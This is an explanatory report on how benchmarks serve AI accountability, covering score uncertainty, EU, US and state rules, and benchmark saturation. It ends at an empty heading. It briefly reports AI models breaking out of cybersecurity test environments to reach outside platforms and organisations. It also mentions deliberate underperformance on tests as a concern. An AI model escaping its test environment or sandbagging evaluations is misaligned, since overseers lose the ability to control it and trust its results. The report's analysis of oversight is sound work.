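# Benchmarks as accountability tools for foundation models: how tests go out of date, what they miss, and what independent evaluation requires

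## What a benchmark is and how a score becomes evidence

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a very broad body of data and can be used for many tasks, such as answering medical questions, writing software and translating letters. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. European Union law calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model", and calls the company that trains and releases it, usually known as the developer, the "provider". Nobody can yet reliably predict what such a model will do by inspecting its internal workings, so developers, customers and governments find out mostly by testing it.

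Much of the testing of foundation models uses benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models or to check one model against a threshold. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review written at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) trace the word to land surveying, where a groove cut into a surface gave surveyors a reference point for measuring heights. They also describe how the uses of benchmarks have widened. Researchers track progress with them, companies advertise with them, and regulators increasingly use them too. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. A test score can therefore become evidence that a model is safe enough to sell, or that a company has met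 a legal duty.

### Tasks, answer key, metric and setup

A question of the kind found in many benchmarks might look like this:

> A technician heats a sealed, rigid flask of gas from 300 to 600 kelvin. What happens to the pressure inside? (A) It halves. (B) It stays the same. (C) It doubles. (D) It quadruples.

The answer key holds the letter C. A program compares the model's letter with the key, records 1 for a match or 0 otherwise, and repeats this for every other question. The metric is the rule that turns these marks into a single number. Here it is accuracy, the share of questions the model got right.

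Many tasks have no single right answer, so grading them takes judgement. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, contains prompts covering 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. An AI model grades each response as safe or unsafe, and the metric is the share of safe responses. Testers call this use of a model as the grader "LLM-as-a-judge".

The score also depends on the prompts, tools, software and computing budget that the model gets during the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives outside testers a long list of settings to record, including how much "reasoning effort" the model may spend, whose servers it runs on and whether its safeguards are switched on. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and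 the EU. The Network says testers should grade every model the same way but may use different prompts for different models. To learn the most a model can do, a tester has to look for the prompts that get the best results from it, a process known as elicitation, because a badly suited prompt reveals little about the model's ability.

Eriksson and colleagues adopt a definition of a benchmark as a combination of test data and metrics that researchers *treat as representing* some task or ability. The flask question and 999 others like it are physics questions, and the claim that they measure "scientific reasoning" is an inference that somebody has to defend. That inference concerns the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what people say it measures.

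### What a score of 85% means

Suppose a model gets 850 of 1,000 questions right. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from the developer Anthropic, proposes treating these questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar ones. Another draw would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures how far such scores typically fall from the score the model would get on the whole pool.

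For marks of 1 or 0 the arithmetic is short. If the model answers a share *p* of questions correctly, the variance of a single mark is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent questions divides that variance by *n*, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011, or about 1.1 percentage points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% confidence interval, about 2.2 points either way, or 82.8% to 87.2%. If testers repeated the test with many new samples of questions, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the score for the full pool. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions. With only 100 questions, the interval would extend 7 points either way.

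Suppose a second model scores 87% on the same test. If we treat the two scores as separate measurements, the 2-point gap has an interval of about 3 points either way, so the two models could well be equally good. Miller recommends comparing them question by question instead, because models tend to miss the same hard questions and this shared difficulty then cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of marks, the interval narrows to just under 2.2 points either way, which still includes zero. Gaps of this size are common in published rankings. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, re-analyses one public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant.

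*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is how well a model does on a fixed list of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The 2.2 points describe the uncertainty in generalized accuracy. The same formula gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and the only uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers to them. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the list but not on the population. Officials nearly always need to know about the population, because people who use a model to treat patients or cause harm will ask it questions other than those 1,000.

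Even for that purpose, the interval is valid only if the questions are independent of one another, and often they are not. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss every question on it. When Miller accounted for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

The formula also leaves out variation from the test setup, such as question wording and the choice of grading model. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) put questions from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice benchmark, to several models in four different wordings, and average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. This effect is modest, and the simple interval is a tolerable guide for a multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key.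 The setup matters more in safety tests graded by models. On 141 AILuminate items, Messing traced 73% of the variance in the average score to the choice of grading model and the ways graders disagreed over particular items and wordings. In the safety application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, so the corrected ones were two to three times as large. Adding questions does not fix this, because a lenient grader scores the new questions leniently too.

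Confidence intervals do not account for every fault in a benchmark. A score can be very precise and still be misleading if the answer key is wrong, the questions were in the model's training data, or the test measures something other than what its name suggests.

### Other ways of testing a model

An evaluation is any structured test of a model, and a benchmark is one kind. The Network's guide uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, but notes that others would call that a benchmark. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI, the American and British governments' AI testing institutes, evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked it questions with known answers and also gave it software tools and multi-step tasks to complete. A scientist watched it work to judge its strengths and limits, and machine-learning experts tried to attack it.

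In the last method, red teaming, skilled people look for ways to make a model misbehave or to get round its safeguards. They change tactics as they learn, which a fixed list of questions cannot do. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that there is none, because the result depends on who was looking and for how long.

Trials with human users, or "human uplift studies", measure something closer to the harm itself than benchmarks do. Researchers give some people access to the model and others only what they would have had anyway, such as an internet search, and compare how well each group carries out a task. A benchmark can show that a model can correctly describe the steps of a laboratory procedure, but it takes a trial with people to show whether a novice using the model can perform them.

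An audit, by contrast, examines the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as outside experts checking a developer's safety and security claims, and judging its systems and practices against standards, with deep access to information the public cannot see. Auditors would look at how well a company guards its models against theft, how it uses them internally and who decides that one is ready for release. The paper argues for going beyond model tests because harm can arise from a model the company never releases, or from poor decisions about a model that tested well. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the point about unreleased models holds regardless, because the public cannot test a model it has no access to.

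### Why officials like benchmarks

Benchmarks have several advantages over these methods for a public authority. They are cheap and quick, so a tester can run one many times while a model is still in training. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, as most regulators are, but warns that they cannot meet every purpose. A sceptic can repeat a test with the same questions and settings to see whether the score holds up. Benchmarks also put different companies' models on one scale. And when the questions and code are public, anyone can inspect what the score is based on, whereas readers of a red team's report have to take much of it on trust.

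Those are good reasons to use benchmarks, but not to use them alone. The Network cautions that testers who want to automate grading tend to favour whatever a machine can easily score, and it suggests using automated tests as a baseline or screening tool alongside human review. *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), graded 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria and found large differences in quality, even among those that developers and policymakers rely on heavily. Experts interviewed for the brief wanted scores presented as inputs to a decision, not as absolutes.

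### What it takes to hold a developer to account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountability" often means little more than good behaviour, and it can be checked against the facts. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls this accountability as a mechanism, as opposed to accountability as a virtue.

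A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. Consequences can include bad publicity as well as fines, and they can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, may expose a failure and leave it to parliament to act. But consequences must be possible, because otherwise, Bovens argues, the actor is merely volunteering information. Transparency is not enough either, since nobody has to read, question or act on a published document.

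A developer that publishes a table of benchmark scores in its launch announcement is being somewhat transparent, but it is not yet accountable to anyone for those scores, because it chose what to publish and no one in particular can demand an explanation. The scores become part of an accountability relationship if the same table goes to a regulator who can ask how the company ran the tests, reject the answer and keep the model off the market.

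### From test to consequence

Several steps separate the test from the consequence, and each needs its own support. The table uses an invented case in which a developer tests whether its model knows enough about dangerous viruses to help someone misuse them.

| Step | In the invented case | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 1,000 questions on laboratory work with viruses | The tasks must resemble what a person would need to know to do harm. |
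| Score | 85% | The setup must bring out what the model can do, and the grading must be right. |
| Claim about risk | The model offers less help than an expert would | Separate evidence must connect scores on this test with help in the real world. |
| Comparison with a threshold | The danger zone starts at 87% | The line must have a reason behind it, and the score must clear it by more than the uncertainty. |
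| Decision | The company releases the model | A different result must have been able to change the decision. |
| Consequence | A regulator reviews the release | Someone outside the company must be able to question the decision and make a bad one costly. |

The score is 2 points below the threshold, but its interval extends to 87.2%, so the test cannot rule out a dangerous level of ability. Better prompts might also have raised the score. Low scores are reassuring when a test measures a dangerous ability, and testing with little effort is the easiest way to get them.

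The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, follows much the same sequence. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, companies that sign the Code evaluate a model using suitable methods, such as benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of harm and compare the model with "risk tiers" that they have defined in terms of its capabilities. The comparison must include a safety margin for, among other things, tests that failed to draw out what the model can do. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must make it acceptable before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards and assessing the model again. The company explains its reasons in a report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules. Before that report, the developer itself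 has defined the tiers, run or commissioned the tests and judged the result.

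## Where laws and official policies rely on tests

The EU's AI Act relies on tests at three stages. Tests help to decide whether a model carries systemic risk, the developer of such a model must then evaluate it, and the European Commission may later run its own evaluation. The United States has no comparable federal law, but it has a voluntary scheme with a secret cybersecurity benchmark, and some states require developers to publish how they assess their models. Under any of these rules, it matters who picks the test, who runs it, who sees the result and what happens after a bad result, which on a test of dangerous abilities means a high score.

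### How the EU decides which models carry systemic risk

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", assessed with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission can also place a model in the class by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on the Commission's own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts.

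The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (basic arithmetical steps), but the article names no benchmark and sets no score. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a fragment of text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore cross the threshold, since 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, when there is no model to test.

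Benchmarks matter more for models below that line. The Commission can bring such a model into the class by decision, but it must consider seven criteria from the Act's Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). One criterion is the model's results on benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, including how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. The others are the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the model's reach among businesses and the number of registered end-users. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, so a high benchmark score does not necessarily decide the outcome. Only the criterion on reach has a numerical threshold, with the law presuming a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

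The Commission must amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks when technical progress makes it necessary, through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so any fixed score would go out of date as those models improved. If benchmarks are to matter much, the Commission will probably have to make these changes often.

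### The proposal to add safety benchmarks

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, asked outside experts how to make more use of benchmarks for this purpose. One study of capability in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* applies principal components analysis, a statistical technique, to models' scores on a varied set of existing benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the technique can compress many scores into one or a few numbers that capture most of the difference between models. Officials could then use those numbers to set a threshold.

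A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), argues that a threshold based only on general capabilities would miss some dangerous models, because a model can be unremarkable on general tests and still be prone to help with a cyberattack. It recommends a "dual trigger", under which officials would consider both a model's general capabilities and its harmful tendencies, as measured by safety benchmarks such as AILuminate. Many models fail more than 10% of AILuminate's prompts, some of which are kept private so that developers cannot prepare for them.

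Safety testing is expensive, so Vanschoren would do it in two tiers:

- **Tier 1** covers every general-purpose model. Each takes a cheap set of capability benchmarks, plus quick tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that scores below a minimum and raises no red flags generally goes no further.
- **Tier 2** covers models that pass the minimum, and any model meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnostics. These take targeted tests for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

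A group of experts from several disciplines would set the minimum. It would also add and retire tests, with a review about every six months.

The two tiers fit poorly with the argument for having two triggers. A model of middling ability that is unusually willing to help with dangerous work on viruses could fall below the Tier 1 minimum, raise no flag for manipulation or loss of control, and so never reach the biological tests. The second trigger is supposed to catch this sort of model. Tier 1 also gives developers a reason to want a low score, though the study calls for safeguards against deliberate underperformance. Finally, a model with bad tendencies but modest abilities would be hard to fit under the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is specific to high-impact capabilities, or under Annex XIII, which refers to evaluations "of capabilities".

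Still, the proposal would let an official body decide which tests count and when they expire, questions that Article 51 leaves open. The proposal is an outside expert's opinion, and the JRC states that it does not represent the Commission's position.

### What developers have to test

*Article 55*, paragraph 1(a), requires the developer of a model in the systemic-risk class to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing, such as red teaming. Paragraph 1(b) separately requires the developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks. In 2025, however, hardly any standardised protocols existed. Vanschoren found that developers were using their own safety frameworks and lacked common standards.

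Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a European technical standard drawn up at the European Commission's request), developers may use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. A company that follows neither has to convince the Commission that its own approach is adequate. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the Commission.

The Code largely lets developers choose their tests. But signatories have to include some open-ended testing to look for abilities that nobody predicted, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers run lighter tests, often automated, at trigger points that they set and justify in advance, such as when training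 has used a certain amount of compute. They do the full assessment before the model goes on the EU market.

The Code requires independent evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test a model before release. A company can do without the independent evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is understandable, but it weakens the duty when evaluators are scarce. After release, the company must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of its model, unless an equally safe model is already available to them. It chooses these evaluators using criteria that it publishes.

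Companies give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework and, before releasing a model, a report on it. They publish only summaries of these documents, and only where that is needed to reduce risks. They must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident.

If the tests go badly, the developer makes the first decision, using risk tiers it defined itself. The AI Office can challenge where the developer set those tiers, but to do so it needs a way to check the developer's evidence.

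### When the Commission tests a model itself

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model in two situations, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The first is when the documents a developer has provided are not enough to tell whether it is complying. The second is when the Office is investigating systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission chooses the tests and can appoint independent experts to run them. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code. The *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows that access to be as deep as an employee's.

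The law does not require the Commission to publish its findings. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer also gets the documents behind those findings, with other parties' business secrets removed. The regulation does not give outsiders a right to this access.

If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards under Article 93. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, provided there is a risk of serious damage and, at first sight, a breach of the Act. A high score on a test of virus knowledge is not in itself a breach, but a developer's failure to assess or reduce the danger can be.

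Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million, so it sets the maximum for the largest developers. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### The first months of enforcement

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models that were already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

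Reports differ on when the AI Office first used its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers and so was well placed to know, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That date fits an interview Euractiv published on 26 August, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week. Some coverage gives the date as 1 September, which seems to be when the Commission confirmed the requests in public. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) places the confirmation at that day's press briefing.

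The Commission sent more than 30 companies questions about copyright. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, such as how they prevent theft of the model and how they monitor its use after release. These developers were also asked how much access they give to external evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers received no request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

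In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's agents also reached external organisations that summer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, how they had changed their risk assessments, and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the AI Office was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The proceedings could open in December or slip into January.

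The first cases under these rules look likely to come from incidents during testing rather than from scores that exceeded a threshold. This is some evidence that regulators find incidents easier to act on than benchmark results. An incident has a date and a victim, and a company cannot easily dispute that it happened, whereas regulators need several steps of argument to show from a score that anyone is in danger.

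It also leaves open whether the Commission can check the scores it receives. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Article 92 already gives the Commission the legal power to do much of this, so they are in effect asking for the means to use it.

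### The secret benchmark in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. The order covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", such as a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the testing scheme.

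Together they develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides whether a model reaches that threshold, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and other officials. The government may, but need not, share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

A developer that joins the scheme can ask whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure who need to strengthen their defences. The access period therefore ends at that early, limited release, not at the public launch. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *BGR Analysis Artificial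 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

A bad result has mild consequences. The order says it must not be read as creating a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. If testing shows that a model is extremely good at breaking into computers, the government can use the 30 days to repair its own systems, but nothing in the order allows it to stop the launch. The whole scheme is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can decline to have its model tested.

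In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) objects that the order concentrates authority in the NSA Director, who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch a mistake. This slightly overstates the case, since three bodies build the benchmark and the Director has to consult others. But they all work for the same administration, and consultation gives none of them a veto. A badly set threshold could remain for years without anyone outside government knowing.

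Secrecy has a serious security justification, although the order does not state it. A realistic test of hacking ability may draw on weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet, or on methods that the NSA itself uses, and publishing the tasks would reveal both to attackers. Publishing the threshold would show adversaries what level of skill the government considers dangerous. Secrecy also prevents developers from training a model on the test questions or tuning it to score just below the threshold.

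These are good reasons to hide the tasks from the public, but not from every outsider. People with security clearance could check whether the tasks are realistic, the grading sound and the threshold sensible, and publish a general verdict without revealing any questions. FAS proposes a similar arrangement, in which federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would act as assessors and the agencies would make the final decision. These centres already have secure premises and, because of limits on their outside work, do not depend on developers' money. FAS accepts that the extra step would take time and resources.

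The plan would protect the benchmark from the influence of AI companies better than from that of the government. The proposed centres already work for the agencies whose benchmark they would check, and might hesitate to embarrass them. A cleared assessor with a duty to report errors would still be a definite improvement on having none.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, which thresholds it uses and how it involves outside evaluators. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office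 of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

The law requires a developer to follow the framework it has published, but it does not prescribe a particular test, require anyone to hire an outside evaluator, or block a release after a bad result. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a false statement about catastrophic risk. A developer with a vague framework therefore faces less legal risk than one that commits to a precise threshold.

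New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027. It sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Federal rules could still override both laws. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

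### The rules side by side

| Rule | What the tests cover | Who chooses them | Who runs them | Who sees the results | Who updates them | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: classification (Article 51, Annex XIII) | General capability, with training compute as a stand-in | The Commission, though Article 51 names no benchmark | Not specified | The Commission | The Commission, by delegated act | The model enters the systemic-risk class and its developer takes on extra duties |
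| EU: developer's evaluation (Article 55, Code of Practice) | Systemic risks, including four that are compulsory | The developer | The developer, plus outside evaluators unless an exception applies | The AI Office; the public gets summaries in some cases | The developer, with a yearly review of its framework | The developer must make the risk acceptable before going ahead |
| EU: Commission's evaluation (Article 92) | Compliance with the Act, or systemic risk | The Commission | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The Commission; the developer sees the evidence if a fine is likely | The Commission | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines for breaches |
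| US: Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber capabilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The federal government | The government; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Early government access if the developer agrees; no power to stop a release |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act from 2027 | Catastrophic risks | The developer | The developer; outside evaluators are optional | The public, in summary; state officials | The developer | No automatic bar on release; penalties for breaking the published framework or misreporting |

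## Why benchmarks stop telling models apart

A rule that relies on test scores only works if models that differ get different scores, and benchmarks become less able to separate models as the models improve. ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from 2019, now largely fails to do so. On the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from June to November 2026 all score 98.5%. The same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, so the models are not equal.

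Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it stops telling models apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. They compared the top five models' scores on each benchmark and recorded 14 of its properties, such as its age, size and whether its questions are public. By their measure, 29 of the 60 are saturated, 14 of them very heavily.

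### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling, the best result anyone can realistically get, and so close together that the gaps could be chance. The ceiling can be lower than 100% if the benchmark itself has errors. For example, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models kept failing on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had checks that rejected correct solutions.

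When the scores bunch together well below the maximum, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation instead. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, which leaves hardly any room for improvement. On LiveBench, whose makers update the questions regularly, the top five are about as close together, but at around 79%. A better model could still pull ahead on LiveBench, and a threshold of 90% there could still be informative next year.

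The study cannot reliably separate saturation from stagnation, a limitation noted in the paper. Nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, so the study uses the highest score any model has achieved, which puts the best model at the ceiling by definition. In practice, its index measures only how close the top models' scores are. LiveBench gets 0.99 out of 1, higher than MATH-500 with 0.92. The 29 "saturated" benchmarks therefore include some that have merely stagnated.

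### How the index works

The calculation compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅. It starts with the number of questions, *n*, and shrinks it to an "effective" number, *n*^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. The default is 0.5, the square root, so the index treats 10,000 questions as if they were 100. The standard error of the gap between the two models is then

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*^α].

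Dividing the gap by this error gives a ratio of signal to noise, and a last step turns the ratio into a number between 0 and 1:

R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

Index = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls quickly towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues label values below 0.01 "very low", then "low" up to 0.3, "moderate" up to 0.7, "high" up to 0.9 and "very high" above that. They count a benchmark as saturated once its index reaches 0.7.

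Here are two invented benchmarks, each with 10,000 questions, under three values of α:

| First and fifth scores | α | Effective questions | SE (points) | R | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% and 90% | 0.5 | 100 | 4.0 | 0.49 | 0.78 | High |
| 60% and 45% | 0.5 | 100 | 7.0 | 2.15 | 0.01 | Very low |
| 92% and 90% | 1 | 10,000 | 0.4 | 4.94 | Nearly 0 | Very low |
| 60% and 45% | 1 | 10,000 | 0.7 | 21.5 | Nearly 0 | Very low |
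| 92% and 90% | 0 | 1 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.998 | Very high |
| 60% and 45% | 0 | 1 | 70 | 0.21 | 0.95 | Very high |

The first benchmark can get the highest or lowest label, depending on a setting the analyst chooses. With α = 1, the formula gives the ordinary standard error, and a 2-point gap on 10,000 questions is nearly five standard errors, far too large to be luck.

Akhtar and colleagues departed from the ordinary formula because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would almost never count as saturated if every question carried full weight. Ordinary standard errors are also often too small. But their correction multiplies the error by the fourth root of *n*, which is 10 for a test of 10,000 questions, whereas Messing's corrections for safety and ideology tests were only two- to threefold. On a large multiple-choice test, the index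 will count some real differences as noise.

The labels err in the other direction, because a benchmark counts as saturated only if the gap is below about 0.6 standard errors, while the usual 95% test treats any gap under 1.96 as possible chance. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, the first and fifth models are 11.4 points apart and R is 1.23. The study labels this low saturation and describes the exam as having strong power to separate models, but the two models are indistinguishable by the 1.96 criterion that the study itself sets out. The inflated errors and the strict labels partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

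To test how much this matters for the main result, Akhtar and colleagues repeated the calculation with other settings and checked whether the benchmarks kept the same order and labels.

| Change from the default | Rank correlation | Benchmarks that kept their label |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% (29 of 60) |
| α = 0 | 0.88 | 23.3% (14 of 60) |
| α = 1 | 0.92 | 18.3% (11 of 60) |

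The order of the benchmarks changed little (a correlation of 1 would mean an identical ranking), and most benchmarks that changed label moved only to a neighbouring one. The invented examples show how labels can change while the order holds. Changing α moves every index in the same direction, and the 92% benchmark stays ahead of the 60% one throughout.

The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but much weaker evidence that "nearly half" are saturated, because another defensible value of α would have given a different share. An official who wanted a rule such as "stop using a test when its index reaches 0.7" would first have to choose a value for α and defend it.

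### Which benchmarks last

Older benchmarks are somewhat more likely to be saturated. Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 42.9% of those released in the past 24 months and 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This trend is not statistically significant by itself, but age is one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when they analyse all the properties together. They attribute this to developers optimising against the same fixed target until the scores converge, although the data cannot prove it. The figure for young benchmarks is arguably more worrying, because it suggests that many tests are saturated before they are two years old.

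The other consistent predictor is size. Larger tests are less saturated, partly because the formula includes the number of questions, *n*. If the benchmark with scores of 92% and 90% had 100 questions instead of 10,000, its index would be 0.98 instead of 0.78, even though the models were the same. The advice to write larger tests is still sound.

Some popular remedies made no clear difference. Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers are about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Tests in several languages look more durable than English-only tests, but they are younger (33 months old on average, compared with 49), which probably explains most of the gap.

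Expert authorship looks more promising. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as one that had resisted saturation despite years of exposure. Good design kept the test useful for years, but it has since become saturated. The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 98.5%.

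Akhtar and colleagues studied too few private benchmarks to tell whether keeping the questions secret makes a benchmark last longer. They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and rejected the idea that secrecy helps, but only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the saturation rate among private benchmarks in general would run from about 7% to 93%, which is compatible with secrecy helping a great deal or not at all. Their advice not to rely on secrecy alone is reasonable, but officials may misread the finding as evidence that secrecy fails.

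Keeping a test set private protects it against contamination, but doesn't stop models from practising on similar questions if the format is predictable. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on the private test set of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in the 2025 competition to 91.25% in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper describes how this can happen without a leak. A developer has a model invent and solve more puzzles in the same style, checks the answers with a program, and trains the model on the correct solutions. Repeating this process can produce millions of examples. If the private puzzles closely resemble the public ones, the model will have practised on puzzles similar to nearly all of those in the private set.

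### Two hard tests and how long they lasted

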